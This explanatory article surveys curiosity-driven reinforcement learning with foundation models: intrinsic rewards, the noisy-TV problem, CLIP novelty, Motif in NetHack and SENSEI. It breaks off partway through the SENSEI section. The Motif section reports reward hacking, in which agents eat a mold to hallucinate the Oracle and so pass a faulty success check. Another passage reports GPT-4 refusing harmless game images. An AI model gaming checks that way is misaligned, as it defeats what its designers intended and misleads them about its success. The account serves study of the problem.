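# Foundation models and curiosity-driven learning: gains in capability and adaptability, and the unpredictability they bring

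## What curiosity rewards are and what pretrained models add to them

Curiosity-driven learning trains artificial agents with rewards that come from their own experience rather than from success at an assigned task. An agent earns reward for reaching something new, surprising or learnable, and that reward determines what it tries next. The idea goes back to the early 1990s, when the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding a program for observations it had failed to predict. Since about 2022, researchers have combined the idea with foundation models, which are large models pretrained on broad data and reused for many tasks. Language models are the best-known kind, and vision-language models handle images as well as text. Researchers hope the combination will produce agents that can do more and adapt faster to surroundings they never trained on. But an agent that chooses what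 to pursue, guided by a model nobody fully understands, may do things its designers did not foresee.

### Reinforcement learning and the trouble with rare rewards

Curiosity rewards plug into reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. At each step $t$ the agent observes a state $s_t$ and takes an action $a_t$. The environment then moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ and returns a number, the reward $r_t$. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. In the standard formulation, which Latyshev and Panov (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, set out, training looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

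$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent starts out acting more or less at random, and the algorithm makes the actions that preceded a reward more likely.

This works well when rewards come often, as with the running score of a video game, but badly when the only reward comes at the exit of a maze or at the end of a long sequence of movements by a robot arm. Until the agent reaches that reward by chance, every attempt scores zero and the algorithm has nothing to reinforce. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) built a maze of nine rooms, started the agent in the room furthest from the goal and gave it a single point for arriving. Agents trained on that point alone did not find the goal in any trial.

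The point for arriving is an extrinsic reward: a training signal for success at a task that someone has set. The usual remedy is to add an intrinsic reward, computed from the agent's own experience:

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{extrinsic}} + \beta \, r_t^{\text{intrinsic}}$$

If the weight $\beta$ is too small, the agent stalls as before, and if it is too large, the agent keeps exploring and neglects the task. In the nine-room maze, agents trained with the combined reward typically reached the goal every time. One can also drop the extrinsic term and see what the agent does.

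### The main intrinsic rewards

The simplest intrinsic reward counts visits. If $N(s)$ is the number of times the agent has been in state $s$, a common bonus is

$$r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(s)}}$$

so a first visit earns 1 and a hundredth visit earns 0.1. On a small board this is fine. In a game that the agent sees as images, hardly any two states are identical, almost everything counts as a first visit, and researchers have to use smoothed estimates of the count.

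Surprisal needs a world model, meaning a learned model $p$ that predicts what the environment does next, given the agent's action. The reward is the negative log probability of what actually happened:

$$r = -\log_2 p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

With a base-2 logarithm, surprisal is measured in bits. If the model gave an outcome a probability of one half, the reward is 1 bit; if it gave a probability of one in a thousand, the reward is about 10 bits. Most implementations compress each image into a short list of numbers, called features or an embedding, and use the squared distance between the predicted and actual features as the reward. This prediction error amounts to surprisal if the errors are assumed to follow a simple bell curve. A popular related method, random network distillation (RND), trains one network to copy the outputs of another that has fixed random weights, and rewards the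 agent where the copy is still inaccurate.

Ensemble disagreement uses several world models $f_1, f_2, \dots$ trained separately, and pays for the spread of their predictions:

$$r = \mathrm{Var}_i\,[f_i(s_t, a_t)]$$

The models make similar predictions where they have had plenty of training data and different ones where they have not. Since the formula doesn't use the real next state, an agent can compute it for an action it has considered but not taken.

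Learning progress compares the world model before and after it has trained on the new observation:

$$r = \log_2 p_{\text{after}}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) - \log_2 p_{\text{before}}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

An observation that leaves the model no better at predicting earns nothing, however odd it was.

Information gain goes one level up, from predictions to beliefs. Let $\theta$ stand for the unknown facts about how the environment works, and $h$ for everything the agent has seen so far. The reward is the distance between the agent's beliefs about $\theta$ after and before the new observation, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

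$$r = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\theta \mid h, s_{t+1}) \,\|\, p(\theta \mid h)\big)$$

Expected information gain is how much the agent's uncertainty would shrink, averaged over the possible observations. Many theorists treat it as the ideal curiosity reward. It is also the hardest to compute, because the agent must keep an explicit set of hypotheses about its world and reweigh all of them at every step.

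### Two screens and a noisy television

To illustrate the differences, suppose an agent looks at each of two screens 100 times. Screen A shows a new coin flip each time, and the agent already knows the coin is fair. Screen B shows the same face each time, but the agent doesn't know beforehand whether it will be heads or tails, which are equally likely.

Each flip on screen A had a probability of one half, so each look gives a reward of 1 bit of surprisal, and 100 looks give 100 bits. The first look at screen B also gives 1 bit, but after that the agent predicts the face with certainty and gets no further reward. If the reward is information gain instead, screen B ranks higher. Screen A has no unknown facts behind it, so its reward is 0. Screen B has one unknown fact with two equally likely values, and the first look settles it, which gives a reward of 1 bit.

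| Reward | Total at screen A | Total at screen B |
|---|---|---|
| Visit count (counting looks at each screen) | about 18.6 | about 18.6 |
| Surprisal | 100 bits | 1 bit |
| Ensemble disagreement (variance of the predicted chance of heads) | 0 | 0.25 |
| Learning progress | 0 | 1 bit |
| Information gain | 0 | 1 bit |

These totals assume ideal learners. If the agent did not know the coin's bias, screen A would also yield between two and three bits of information over the hundred flips, most of it early on, while the surprisal reward would still total about a hundred bits.

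So an agent that maximises surprisal sits in front of screen A for good. This is the noisy-TV problem: random noise attracts a surprise-seeking agent, which can never learn to predict it. The noise can come from a television that is already on, or from one that the agent switches on itself because its actions include pressing the remote. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, prove the general rule behind the example:

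$$\text{expected surprisal} = \text{information gain} + H(s_{t+1} \mid h, a_t, \theta)$$

The last term is the randomness that remains even when you know exactly how the environment works. It accounts for all 100 bits at screen A and none at screen B. It does not shrink with experience, so training the agent for longer will not end its attraction to the noise.

### The 2018 large-scale study

Surprisal nonetheless did very well in its first large trial. Burda and colleagues ran agents in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two-player Pong, two simulated-physics tasks and two 3D mazes. Apart from a few side experiments, such as the maze with its single point, the agents received no extrinsic reward. The researchers also withheld the end-of-game signal, because an agent can learn to survive from that signal alone. They used game scores only to measure the result.

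The best-performing agents predicted features from a network trained to guess which action led from one image to the next, so the features captured mainly what the agent could affect. These agents outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games, compared with 70% for agents that used features from an untrained random network. In Super Mario Bros., an agent trained on 2,048 parallel copies of the game reached 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses.

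An agent rewarded only for curiosity can score points in a game even though it never sees the score. In Breakout, where a ball knocks out bricks, each hit leaves a more complicated pattern that is harder to predict, so the agent earns more reward. Losing the last life brings back the full wall, which the world model predicts perfectly, so the agent earns no reward for it. This alone makes staying alive worth more than dying. Burda and colleagues suggest that designers lay out their games so that making progress and seeing new things tend to go together. If they are right, the result depends as much on the games as on the method. In a few games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents did worse than random ones.

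The study also gives early evidence of adaptability and unpredictability, the two themes of the later work. Agents trained only on the first Mario level learned the second faster than agents starting from scratch. When the colours also changed from day to night, the learned features still carried over but the random ones did not. In an unplanned result, curious agents playing each other at Pong learned to keep the ball in play for so long that the emulator hit a limit and began cycling through random background colours.

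The researchers recreated the thought experiment by putting a television in the nine-room maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel to a random one. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents reached the goal consistently after a very long run.

### Repairs, and what they cost

Later experiments measured the attraction more directly. In *World Discovery Models*, Azar, Piot and colleagues (2019) placed a randomly jumping object in one room and a stationary object in another, and counted how often agents saw each in 400-step episodes. An agent rewarded for prediction error saw the random object 158.3 times on average and the stationary one 0.1 times. The researchers' own agent, NDIGO, earned reward when its latest observation improved its prediction of a later one, which approximates information gain. The version that predicted four steps ahead saw the random object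 1.4 times on average and the stationary one 300.4 times.

But the result depended on how far ahead the agent looked. When the object wandered one cell at a time instead of jumping, its current position helped predict its next one, and the versions that looked one or two steps ahead spent nearly the whole episode watching it. Only the four-step version avoided this. A plain version of learning progress, which compared the current network with a slightly older copy, did little better than random movement even on the easy problem, because a reward with the right formula can still fail if the agent estimates it badly.

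Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, improved that estimate by training a second network to predict the old model's error. They tested it on a car in a valley, with an extra action that replaced the agent's view with random numbers. The noise cut the share of states their agent visited from 76.5% to 67.0%. The share fell from 91.2% to 61.0% for ensemble disagreement, and from 90.9% to 12.8% for the inverse-dynamics curiosity of the 2018 study. Without the noise, however, their method explored less than the methods it was meant to replace. Noise can also have a fairly mild effect. In a four-room maze in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), an RND agent spent roughly two to four times as long in the noisy room as an agent that pursued a fixed goal, yet its success rate fell by only about 11%, compared with 8% for the other agent.

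Elmoznino and colleagues tried to avoid the repeated retraining with in-context learning, in which a model's predictions improve from material in its input, with no change to its weights. They tested this on the code-breaking game Mastermind, among other tasks. In a noisy variant, pegs of one undisclosed colour turned into random colours before the player got feedback. Policies trained on surprisal were close to the best possible in the ordinary game but worse than random guessing in the noisy one, while policies trained on learning progress still did well. The researchers also showed that rewards based on learning progress approach true information gain as trials accumulate if each trial is independent of the last, as in Mastermind. But when the next state depends on the current one, as in nearly every game and robot task, no reward built from a finite number of the model's predictions can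 match true information gain in general.

### What each side lacks

An agent that maximised information gain exactly would ignore screen A. But it would still value screen B at 1 bit, whether the face showed which of two doors was locked or which of two wallpapers hung in the hall. Curiosity alone treats all learnable novelty as equal, and most of what there is to learn about any place is unimportant detail like the wallpaper. The designers of Atari games had already removed much of this detail.

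Pretrained models have the opposite gap. A language model can judge interestingness, meaning which states or tasks people would find worth exploring, but it has never tried the particular maze, codebase or laboratory at hand. Its judgement comes from training on an enormous amount of human writing, which mentions keys, doors and tools far more often than the arrangement of floor tiles. That judgement is an imperfect proxy. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports a mismatch between the goals that models and people choose.

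Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues argue this second point forcefully in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), a position paper co-written by Schmidhuber. The classic curious agent started out ignorant and learned everything as it explored, whereas a language model in use starts with vast knowledge and fixed weights. Making its output more random, or searching over many candidate answers, changes which outputs are drawn from the model but not its predictions about the environment. They conclude that current language-model agents explore "stochastically" rather than curiously.

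In-context learning improves a model's predictions about the environment as observations accumulate in the input, with no change to the weights. Amayuelas and colleagues accept this but argue that the agent still does not choose its actions to improve its predictions, and that the improvement disappears once the observations drop out of the input. The second point seems weaker, since software around the model can store notes. The first seems stronger because an agent can learn a good deal from what happens to it without ever looking for the observation that would teach it most.

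### Four ways to pair them

Researchers have combined curiosity rewards with pretrained models in roughly four ways, which differ in how much the model does. In the most limited, the model only encodes states, turning each image into an embedding, and a conventional curiosity formula measures the embedding's novelty. The model can also judge states, as in Motif, which turns a language model's preferences into a reward for playing the game NetHack. It can propose goals, as in OMNI and Intelligent Go-Explore, where a language model chooses what to explore next. Or the model can itself be the learner, as in CDE, which adds curiosity bonuses when training language models to reason. A survey, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), matches bonuses of this last kind to older ones such as RND and visit counts.

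These roles overlap, and some systems combine two of them, but the division helps explain where an agent's behaviour comes from. If the model only encodes, the agent pursues whatever the curiosity formula rewards, and the model affects only which states look alike. The model's preferences directly influence what the agent pursues if it judges or proposes.

### Novelty measured in CLIP embeddings

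The encoding approach is the easiest to test because one can replace the encoder without changing the formula. Gupta, Karkus and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Foundation Models for Semantic Novelty in Reinforcement Learning*, using CLIP, a model trained on image-caption pairs to give matching images and texts similar embeddings. They used CLIP without further training on the task and reported better exploration than earlier methods in mazes with rare rewards.

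Andres and Del Ser (2024), in *Fostering Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning with Pretrained Foundation Models*, took the method apart. They worked in MiniGrid, a set of small grid mazes that the computer generates afresh for each episode. Their intrinsic reward was

$$r = \frac{\lVert \mathrm{clip}(s_{t+1}) - \mathrm{clip}(s_t) \rVert_2}{\sqrt{N_{\text{ep}}(s_{t+1})}}$$

The numerator is the distance between the CLIP embeddings of two successive images, so an action earns a larger reward if it visibly changes the scene. The denominator is the visit count again, reset each episode, which stops the agent from repeatedly earning a reward by opening and closing the same door. The comparison method, RIDE, uses the same formula with an embedding that the agent learns during training.

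They also varied the input to the reward calculation. In the partial condition, the input was what the agent saw, a seven-by-seven square of cells with walls blocking the view. In the full condition, it was the whole map. The agent's policy used the partial view in both cases, so the extra information could influence training but not help the agent choose a move. The table gives the millions of steps each method needed to settle on the best policy; a dash means it never did.

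| Maze | RIDE, partial | CLIP, partial | RIDE, full | CLIP, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRoom, 7 small rooms | 1.53 | 4.03 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| MultiRoom, 7 larger rooms | – | – | – | 2.80 |
| MultiRoom, 12 large rooms | – | – | – | 4.06 |
| KeyCorridor, smaller | 6.82 | 5.29 | 2.07 | 5.13 |
| KeyCorridor, larger | – | 17.06 | 7.92 | 8.15 |
| ObstructedMaze | 39.03 | 19.92 | 29.02 | 16.53 |

Full state information helped nearly everywhere, and only CLIP with the full map learned the two larger MultiRoom mazes. This benefit was not guaranteed, because earlier work had found novelty hard to compute from a full map, where one step changes very little. In the KeyCorridor mazes, however, where the agent has to find a key and open a locked door, RIDE learned faster than CLIP when both had the full map. Andres and Del Ser suspect that the greater variety of objects there helped RIDE learn a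 good embedding, while CLIP's stayed frozen.

Much of CLIP's speed came from the count in the denominator. Without it, CLIP needed 25.32 million steps instead of 4.06 million in the twelve-room maze, and 11.89 million instead of 2.80 million in the seven larger rooms. RIDE failed in both environments with or without the count. The pretrained embedding can therefore partly replace the count, but training takes much longer.

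I̶t is worth being careful about how much of this to credit to pretraining.

The runs used three random seeds per setting, and the researchers tuned $\beta$ separately for each method and maze. CLIP worked from colour pictures and RIDE from a compact symbolic code, so the two methods differed in more than their embeddings. The full-map reward also needs a simulator that can supply the map during training, which a robot in an unfamiliar building does not have. The formula does not guard against noise either. A television showing random pictures would produce a large CLIP distance at every step, but these mazes did not contain one.

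CLIP distance also captures little of what people care about, because it registers that two images differ but not whether the difference matters. *What You Think is What You See* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses more of the model's knowledge in a system called GLANCE. A vision-language model predicts in writing what it will see after its next action. A small network translates the model's internal representation of that prediction into the space of image embeddings, and the agent is rewarded for the mismatch with what it then sees. When task rewards were rare, the success rate in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban rose from 0.61 to 0.74, and the average over five kinds of task rose from 0.76 to 0.80. The reward is still a prediction error, so the arithmetic of the two screens also applies to it.

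Pretraining caused a further problem in GLANCE. The model's representations were so rich that the projector soon learned superficial ways to match them to the images, and the reward faded before the agent had explored much. Li and colleagues call this "curiosity drain". They reset the projector to random weights whenever its error stops changing. The error then jumps and, in their runs, the success rate starts to rise again.

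## Motif: a language model's preferences as a reward in NetHack

In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) used a pretrained model to judge events rather than to measure how much a scene had changed. They had a language model choose which of two events from the game NetHack was better for the player, then trained a reward function on those choices.

### A game with few rewards

In NetHack, a game from 1987, the player descends through more than 50 dungeon levels to fetch the Amulet of Yendor and carry it back to the surface. Every game has a newly generated dungeon, death is permanent, and winning usually takes between 10,000 and 100,000 turns. An agent that learned only from winning would therefore never receive a reward.

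Researchers therefore set smaller tasks in the NetHack Learning Environment, a version of the game built for training agents. Klissarov and colleagues used five. The score task rewards each gain in the game's own score, and these gains come fairly often. Three staircase tasks give 50 points for entering the second, third or fourth level and nothing before that. The oracle task gives 50 points for finding the Oracle, a character who lives at least five levels down.

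Klissarov and colleagues tried three older curiosity rewards in NetHack, RND and two later novelty bonuses, and none did significantly better than training with the score alone. The dungeon changes every game, so an agent can always find new corridors, but few of them matter.

### From pairs of messages to a reward

NetHack displays a short message, such as "The door opens." or "You kill the newt!", on about 10% to 20% of its screens. These messages served as captions for what was happening. To collect them, Klissarov and colleagues trained a standard agent for a billion steps to raise the game score, saved 100 games every 100 million steps, and repeated the process ten times. They drew 500,000 pairs from about ten million observations. The data included what appeared on the screen, but not the agent's actions or rewards.

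The 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 then compared the messages in each pair. Its instructions were to recall information about NetHack, analyse both messages, and choose the first, the second or neither. The prompt also included a hint to prefer agents that maximise the score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down stairs.

In one published example, Llama 2 chose "There is a staircase up here. You see here an orcish helm." over "It's solid stone." Its explanation was that the helmet would help in combat and the staircase might lead deeper into the dungeon. The choice was sensible, but half of the reasoning was wrong because the staircase leads up.

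Asking a large language model about every step of a training run that lasts billions of steps would take far too long. So the researchers trained a small network, the reward model, to reproduce the choices. It reads a message $o$ and outputs a number $r(o)$. The difference between two such numbers gives the probability that the first message is the better one:

$$P[o_1 \succ o_2] = \frac{e^{r(o_1)}}{e^{r(o_1)} + e^{r(o_2)}}$$

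Training adjusts the network to reduce a cross-entropy loss, which for a single pair is

$$\ell = \begin{cases} -\ln P[o_1 \succ o_2] & \text{if the language model chose the first} \\ -\ln P[o_2 \succ o_1] & \text{if it chose the second} \\ \text{the average of the two} & \text{if it chose neither} \end{cases}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the untrained network gives the staircase message 0.2 and the stone message 0.6. The formula then gives a probability of 0.40 that the staircase is better. Since Llama 2 chose the staircase, the loss is $-\ln 0.40$, or about 0.91. Training raises the staircase's number and lowers the stone's, in proportion to the 0.60 probability that the network gave the wrong answer. If the numbers reach 1.5 and −0.5, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If Llama 2 had answered "neither", the same gap would give a loss of 1.13, and training would pull the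 two numbers together until they were equal, where the loss is at its minimum of 0.69.

Across 500,000 pairs, this puts all the messages on one scale. Klissarov and colleagues shifted and rescaled the outputs to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and then changed them once more before giving them to the agent:

$$r_{\text{int}}(o) = \begin{cases} r(o) / N(o)^3 & \text{if } r(o) \text{ is at or above the median} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

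The cut-off at the median removes noise from Llama 2's less reliable choices and means the agent receives no penalty for a bad message. $N(o)$ counts how often the message has appeared in the current game, so the reward for a second "The door opens." is an eighth of the first, and the reward for a third is a twenty-seventh. However often the agent opens and closes doors, the total reward for that message stays below about 1.2 times the first reward.

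The count was essential. Without it, the reward encouraged the agent to seek armour and weapons that its available actions didn't let it use, and the agent got stuck in endless loops. As with the CLIP reward in the grid mazes, part of the success came from simple counting.

In the last stage, the agent learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, without further use of the language model. It trains on this intrinsic reward, either alone or added to the extrinsic reward.

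### Scores, staircases and pets

On the score task, agents trained on the intrinsic reward alone scored higher than agents trained on the score itself, and agents trained on both did better still. Klissarov and colleagues believed this was the first time that a purely intrinsic reward had outperformed the task's own reward on a complex task where rewards come fairly often. The language model's judgements mattered, and not just the presence of messages, because a control version that gave the same reward for every message without using a language model was not competitive.

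The result is a little less surprising because the prompt named killing monsters, collecting gold and descending as ways to raise the score. This hint contained information about the extrinsic reward. With a "zero-knowledge" prompt that omitted the hint, agents still performed well, but the one-sentence hint helped a good deal.

The three kinds of agent also played differently. Agents trained on the score rushed downstairs, where new levels bring points and gold, and met monsters they were too weak to fight. Those trained on the intrinsic reward lived longer, killed more monsters and gained more experience. Agents trained on both rewards built up their strength and then used it to go deeper, which shortened their lives. Every player starts with a pet, and killing it earns points, so the score-trained agents killed theirs in 99.4% of games. Agents trained on the intrinsic reward did so in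 33.4% of games, although this rate varied widely between runs.

On the first staircase task, Motif learned faster than RND but ended up slightly behind. On the deeper staircase tasks, agents trained on the task reward, with or without RND, never reached level 3 or level 4, while Motif agents made substantial progress even without the task reward. Agents trained with Motif's combined reward succeeded about 30% of the time on the oracle task, on which earlier methods had made no meaningful progress without human demonstrations.

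Klissarov and colleagues attribute much of this to anticipation. A conventional novelty bonus rewards the agent when it sees the unfamiliar room, and the agent then has to learn that opening the door earlier led there. Motif rewards the agent as soon as the message "The door opens." appears. "You find a hidden door." also ranked near the top, because Llama 2 had learned from its training text to associate doors with progress. The ranking had oddities, including that longer messages generally ranked higher.

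### Model size and wording

In the original experiments, agents reached the level 3 staircase more often when their reward came from the 13-billion- or 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 than when it came from the 7-billion version. The advantage of larger models shrank with the newer Llama 3.1. Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024) reran Motif with it in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* and found no significant difference between the 8-billion and 70-billion versions on the score and oracle tasks.

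Designers can also steer the agent by changing the prompt. Compared with the zero-knowledge prompt, asking the language model to prefer gold led to agents that collected 106% more of it, and asking it to prefer combat led to 150% more kills. Asking it to prefer going down the dungeon had a smaller effect, 17%. As a side effect, the combat prompt moved the game's question "Really attack the little dog?" up the ranking, although harming the pet had been among the least preferred events under the default prompt.

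Klissarov and colleagues also tested the effect of small changes in wording. They wrote a second prompt with nearly the same meaning, which called the captions "messages" instead of "descriptions" and asked the model to comment on its uncertainty. The agents' performance on the score task did not change significantly, but on the oracle task they learned a completely different way to succeed.

### The hallucinated Oracle

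With the default prompt and both rewards, the agents that "found" the Oracle almost never left the first level of the dungeon, but had learned a long routine instead. An agent first had to survive, often for thousands of turns, until it met a yellow mold, a fungus-like monster. It killed the mold and ate the corpse, which in NetHack causes hallucinations. A hallucinating player sees monsters as other characters chosen at random. The agent then looked for another monster and, contrary to its normal behaviour, did not attack it, even if the monster attacked first. If the agent survived long enough, the monster would eventually look like the Oracle. The success check used only the neighbouring character's appearance, so it counted the task as complete and gave the agent the 50 points.

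Agents trained only on the task reward never discovered this routine, and those trained only on the intrinsic reward played much as people do. Klissarov and colleagues called this "misalignment by composition", in which two rewards that each produce acceptable behaviour produce unacceptable behaviour when added together.

This can happen in two ways. The first results from adding the rewards together. Suppose behaviour X earns 10 points from the first reward and 0 from the second, Y earns 0 and 10, and Z earns 7 from each. An agent trained on the first reward alone settles on X, and one trained on the second settles on Y. An agent trained on the sum settles on Z, which earns 14 points, while X and Y earn 10 each. Someone who tested the rewards separately would not have seen Z. In *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026) deliberately use this property by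 mixing a few rewards in different proportions to give an agent behaviours that no single reward would teach.

The other way depends on skill, and it fits the Oracle case better. The task reward was faulty from the beginning, since any agent that reached the goal by hallucinating would have received it. An agent trained on that reward alone never survived long enough to do so. With the intrinsic reward, the agent learned to survive and kill monsters. That reward was also high for the game's messages offering a corpse to eat, so the agent was rewarded for several steps of the routine before it received any task reward.

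Once an agent had found the result by chance, the task reward far outweighed the intrinsic reward. In these runs the researchers multiplied the intrinsic reward by 0.1 and the task reward by 10. A message one standard deviation above average added 0.1 on its first appearance, whereas finding a real or imagined Oracle added 500.

The task reward was therefore harmless only when the agent was incompetent. Still, a designer who tested each reward separately would have found no problem, so such tests are a poor guide to how an agent will behave when trained on the two rewards combined. A stricter check for success would have caught this particular shortcut. Klissarov and colleagues built a version of the task that counts success only when the agent is not hallucinating, and Motif agents still solved it, though less often.

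Agents trained on judgements from the reworded prompt had the same faulty check and the same task reward, but they went down through the dungeon and looked for the real Oracle. Changing a few words in the prompt had altered some of Llama 2's preferences, and therefore the reward, and over months of simulated play this led the agents to a different strategy. This sensitivity probably didn't show in the score task because many styles of play earn points, while the oracle task rewards only one event.

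Dharna, Lu and colleagues (*AI Finds A Way*, 2026) include the hallucinating agents among 26 anecdotes of AI systems that found solutions their designers had not expected. They argue that foundation models have not stopped AI systems from satisfying the letter of an objective but not its intent, and can make the problem worse.

### Objections to the method

Motif needs text, which NetHack provides as captions but a robot arm or a simulated walker does not. Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* that the method cannot be applied directly to such settings. Klissarov and colleagues argue that rough descriptions of events are enough, and that models able to read images could make captions unnecessary. SENSEI later used such models.

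The need for an existing dataset is a more awkward problem. The captions came from agents that had trained for a billion steps on the game score, so even the "intrinsic only" agents depended on an extrinsic reward that somebody had already managed to optimise. Zheng and colleagues observe that an intrinsic reward is supposed to remove this difficulty. The original paper has a partial answer. One test removed every pair that included an observation from a game scoring above 700, and another kept only pairs from the middle half of the score distribution. Performance barely fell in either case, and it collapsed only when a few tens of thousands of pairs remained. But the remaining games still came from agents trained on the score, so the tests show that Motif doesn't need a good dataset, but not whether it could start from nothing.

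Zheng and colleagues showed that a system close to Motif, called ONI, can learn its reward while the agent trains. Like Motif, ONI needs captions. It collects them from the agent and sends the most recent ones to Llama 3.1 8B, which runs on a separate machine while the game continues. In ONI's best version, the language model labels each caption helpful or unhelpful, and a small classifier extends the labels to captions the model has not seen. Over two billion steps, or about 20 hours, the language model labelled some 810,000 captions, a tiny fraction of what the agent saw. ONI matched Motif on every task except the oracle task, where it still did well. Even a plain lookup table of labelled captions came close.

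Neither system shows the language model the consequences of its judgements. Llama 2 compared isolated sentences, without information about what the agent had been doing or what happened next, and in Motif its answers were final before the agent took its first step. ONI keeps labelling during training, but its language model also sees only one caption at a time. Klissarov and colleagues defend the division of labour by arguing that judging is often easier than acting. The language model supplies common sense, and reinforcement learning finds out what works. They fixed the reward in advance for simplicity. This is a fair defence of the method's efficiency, but it doesn't address the failures described above. A language model that could see the agent chase armour it could not wear, or eat a mold on the first level and wait, could have given that behaviour a low rating.

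Matthews and colleagues note that an agent can raise its score indefinitely by staying on the first level and killing weak monsters as they appear, so outscoring an agent trained on score is little evidence of progress toward the Amulet.

### NetHack since Motif

Newer agents have surpassed those trained in 2023, although Motif's reward remained useful for some time. When Henaff and colleagues ran every method for 30 billion steps, Motif still beat training on the game score alone. Their own system trains several policies, each with its own reward, and a controller that decides which one acts. When they added Motif's reward to one of the policies, the system set a new record for game score.

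Matthews and colleagues used five hand-written rewards, for exploring the map, going back upstairs, finding better armour, eating and gaining experience, and no language model. Their controller adjusts the weights on these rewards during play. After 40 billion steps, theirs was the only method whose agents regularly reached both the Gnomish Mines, a side branch of the dungeon, and the Oracle.

Language models now play the game themselves, which is the larger change. Klissarov and colleagues tried this in 2023, but their agent made no progress. The usual measure today comes from *BALROG*, a benchmark that tests language-model agents on games. The score is based on the deepest dungeon level and the highest experience level an agent reached, and it gives the percentage of human games that were won after reaching that point.

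Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026), in *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, compared how 14 language models played when they gave the game's ordinary commands and when they chose among 78 ready-made skills in code, such as exploring a level or fighting a nearby monster. They also trained two small models by reinforcement learning on the game score. Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRO-LONG*, gave agents a log of everything that had happened, which they could search by writing code.

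| Agent | Progression | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| 14 language models, ordinary commands | 0.69% | average |
| The same models, code skills | 1.98% | average |
| Qwen-3.5-4B, code skills, trained on the score | 4.36% | average over three training runs |
| GPT-6 Astra, *BALROG*'s own set-up | 20.61% | best of five games |
| GPT-5.6 with a searchable log | 25.66% | best first game |
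| GPT-5.6, log kept over five games | 24.5% | best of the five, averaged over ten series |
| GPT-5.6, log kept over five games | 40.8% | best game in any series |

The last rows give the best of five games, which overstates the agent's typical performance because results vary a great deal from game to game. The five games also share a random seed, so part of the improvement may come from remembering the dungeon. But GPT-5.6 without the log of earlier games averaged only 13.5% on the same measure, so the log clearly helped.

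None of these figures can be compared with Motif's, because Klissarov and colleagues reported game scores and success rates. Learned rewards still have the advantage that an agent trained with Motif plays without consulting a language model. By contrast, Cupiał and colleagues put the average cost of a game at $4.35 with ordinary commands and $0.59 with skills. Rates like these would be prohibitive over billions of steps.

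## SENSEI: interestingness and uncertainty combined in a learned world model

In Motif, Llama 2 compared NetHack's messages, and a count of repeated messages kept the agent from collecting the same reward forever. Images from a robot's camera have no captions, and repeats are hard to count. *SENSEI* (Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues, 2025) instead has GPT-4 compare images, and replaces the count with a measure of the agent's uncertainty. The agent also learns to predict the reward derived from GPT-4's judgements, so it can estimate how interesting a situation would be before reaching it.

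### First data, then GPT-4's judgements

An agent cannot know that something is interesting before trying it, which Sancaktar and colleagues call a chicken-or-egg problem. A robot arm has to open a drawer at least once, even by accident, before a language model can rank pictures of open drawers above pictures of an arm in the air. The first stage of SENSEI therefore only collects experience, without using a pretrained model.

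The experience comes from Plan2Explore (Sekar et al., 2020). A Plan2Explore agent trains a world model on everything it has seen, along with an ensemble of small networks that predict the world model's next internal state. It then trains its policy on sequences of actions imagined inside the world model, with a reward for reaching places where the ensemble's predictions disagree. The agent can therefore head for places it has never visited.

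Sancaktar and colleagues ran Plan2Explore for 500,000 steps in MiniHack, a kit for building small levels from parts of NetHack, and for a million steps in Robodesk, a simulated robot arm at a desk with buttons, blocks, a ball, a drawer and a sliding cabinet. Using Plan2Explore addresses one objection to Motif, whose captions came from agents that had already trained on the game score.

The second stage follows Motif but uses images instead of messages. GPT-4 compared pairs of images from this experience (100,000 pairs for each MiniHack task and 200,000 for Robodesk) and answered in one word which image was more interesting. A small network then learned to reproduce these choices, and the number it outputs for an image is the semantic reward.

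GPT-4 needed a lot of help to compare images from MiniHack. It sometimes refused and returned a content-violation error. The researchers suspected that the default character's horned helmet looked demonic, so they redrew every character as a tourist in a Hawaiian shirt. GPT-4 also confused the stairs into a level with the stairs out, so they replaced the entrance stairs with floor in the images. They also told it in text whether the agent was carrying a key.

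In Robodesk the arm often hid the objects, so the researchers had GPT-4 judge each pair from two camera angles and kept only the 139,409 pairs on which the two answers agreed. The answers differed on about three pairs in ten. A different version of GPT-4 judged each angle, so these differences could come from the version or the camera. At the prices the researchers paid per comparison, judging the pairs from both angles cost roughly $1,200.

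The prompts also contained a fair amount of human opinion. For MiniHack, the researchers wrote that "finding items, collecting items and exploring new rooms is crucial". For Robodesk, they listed holding an object, pushing things and stacking blocks as interesting, and "just stretching your arm without interactions" as a sign of a dull image. The Plan2Explore agent, the main rival, mostly stretched its arm, so the first prompt marked its typical behaviour as uninteresting. This makes a later test with a more general prompt important.

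### A world model that predicts interestingness

The final stage starts a new agent, built on DreamerV3, a widely used algorithm that learns a world model and trains its policy inside it. DreamerV3 compresses experience into two lists of numbers: a memory $h_t$ of what has happened so far and a summary $z_t$ of the present moment. Three learned functions keep them up to date:

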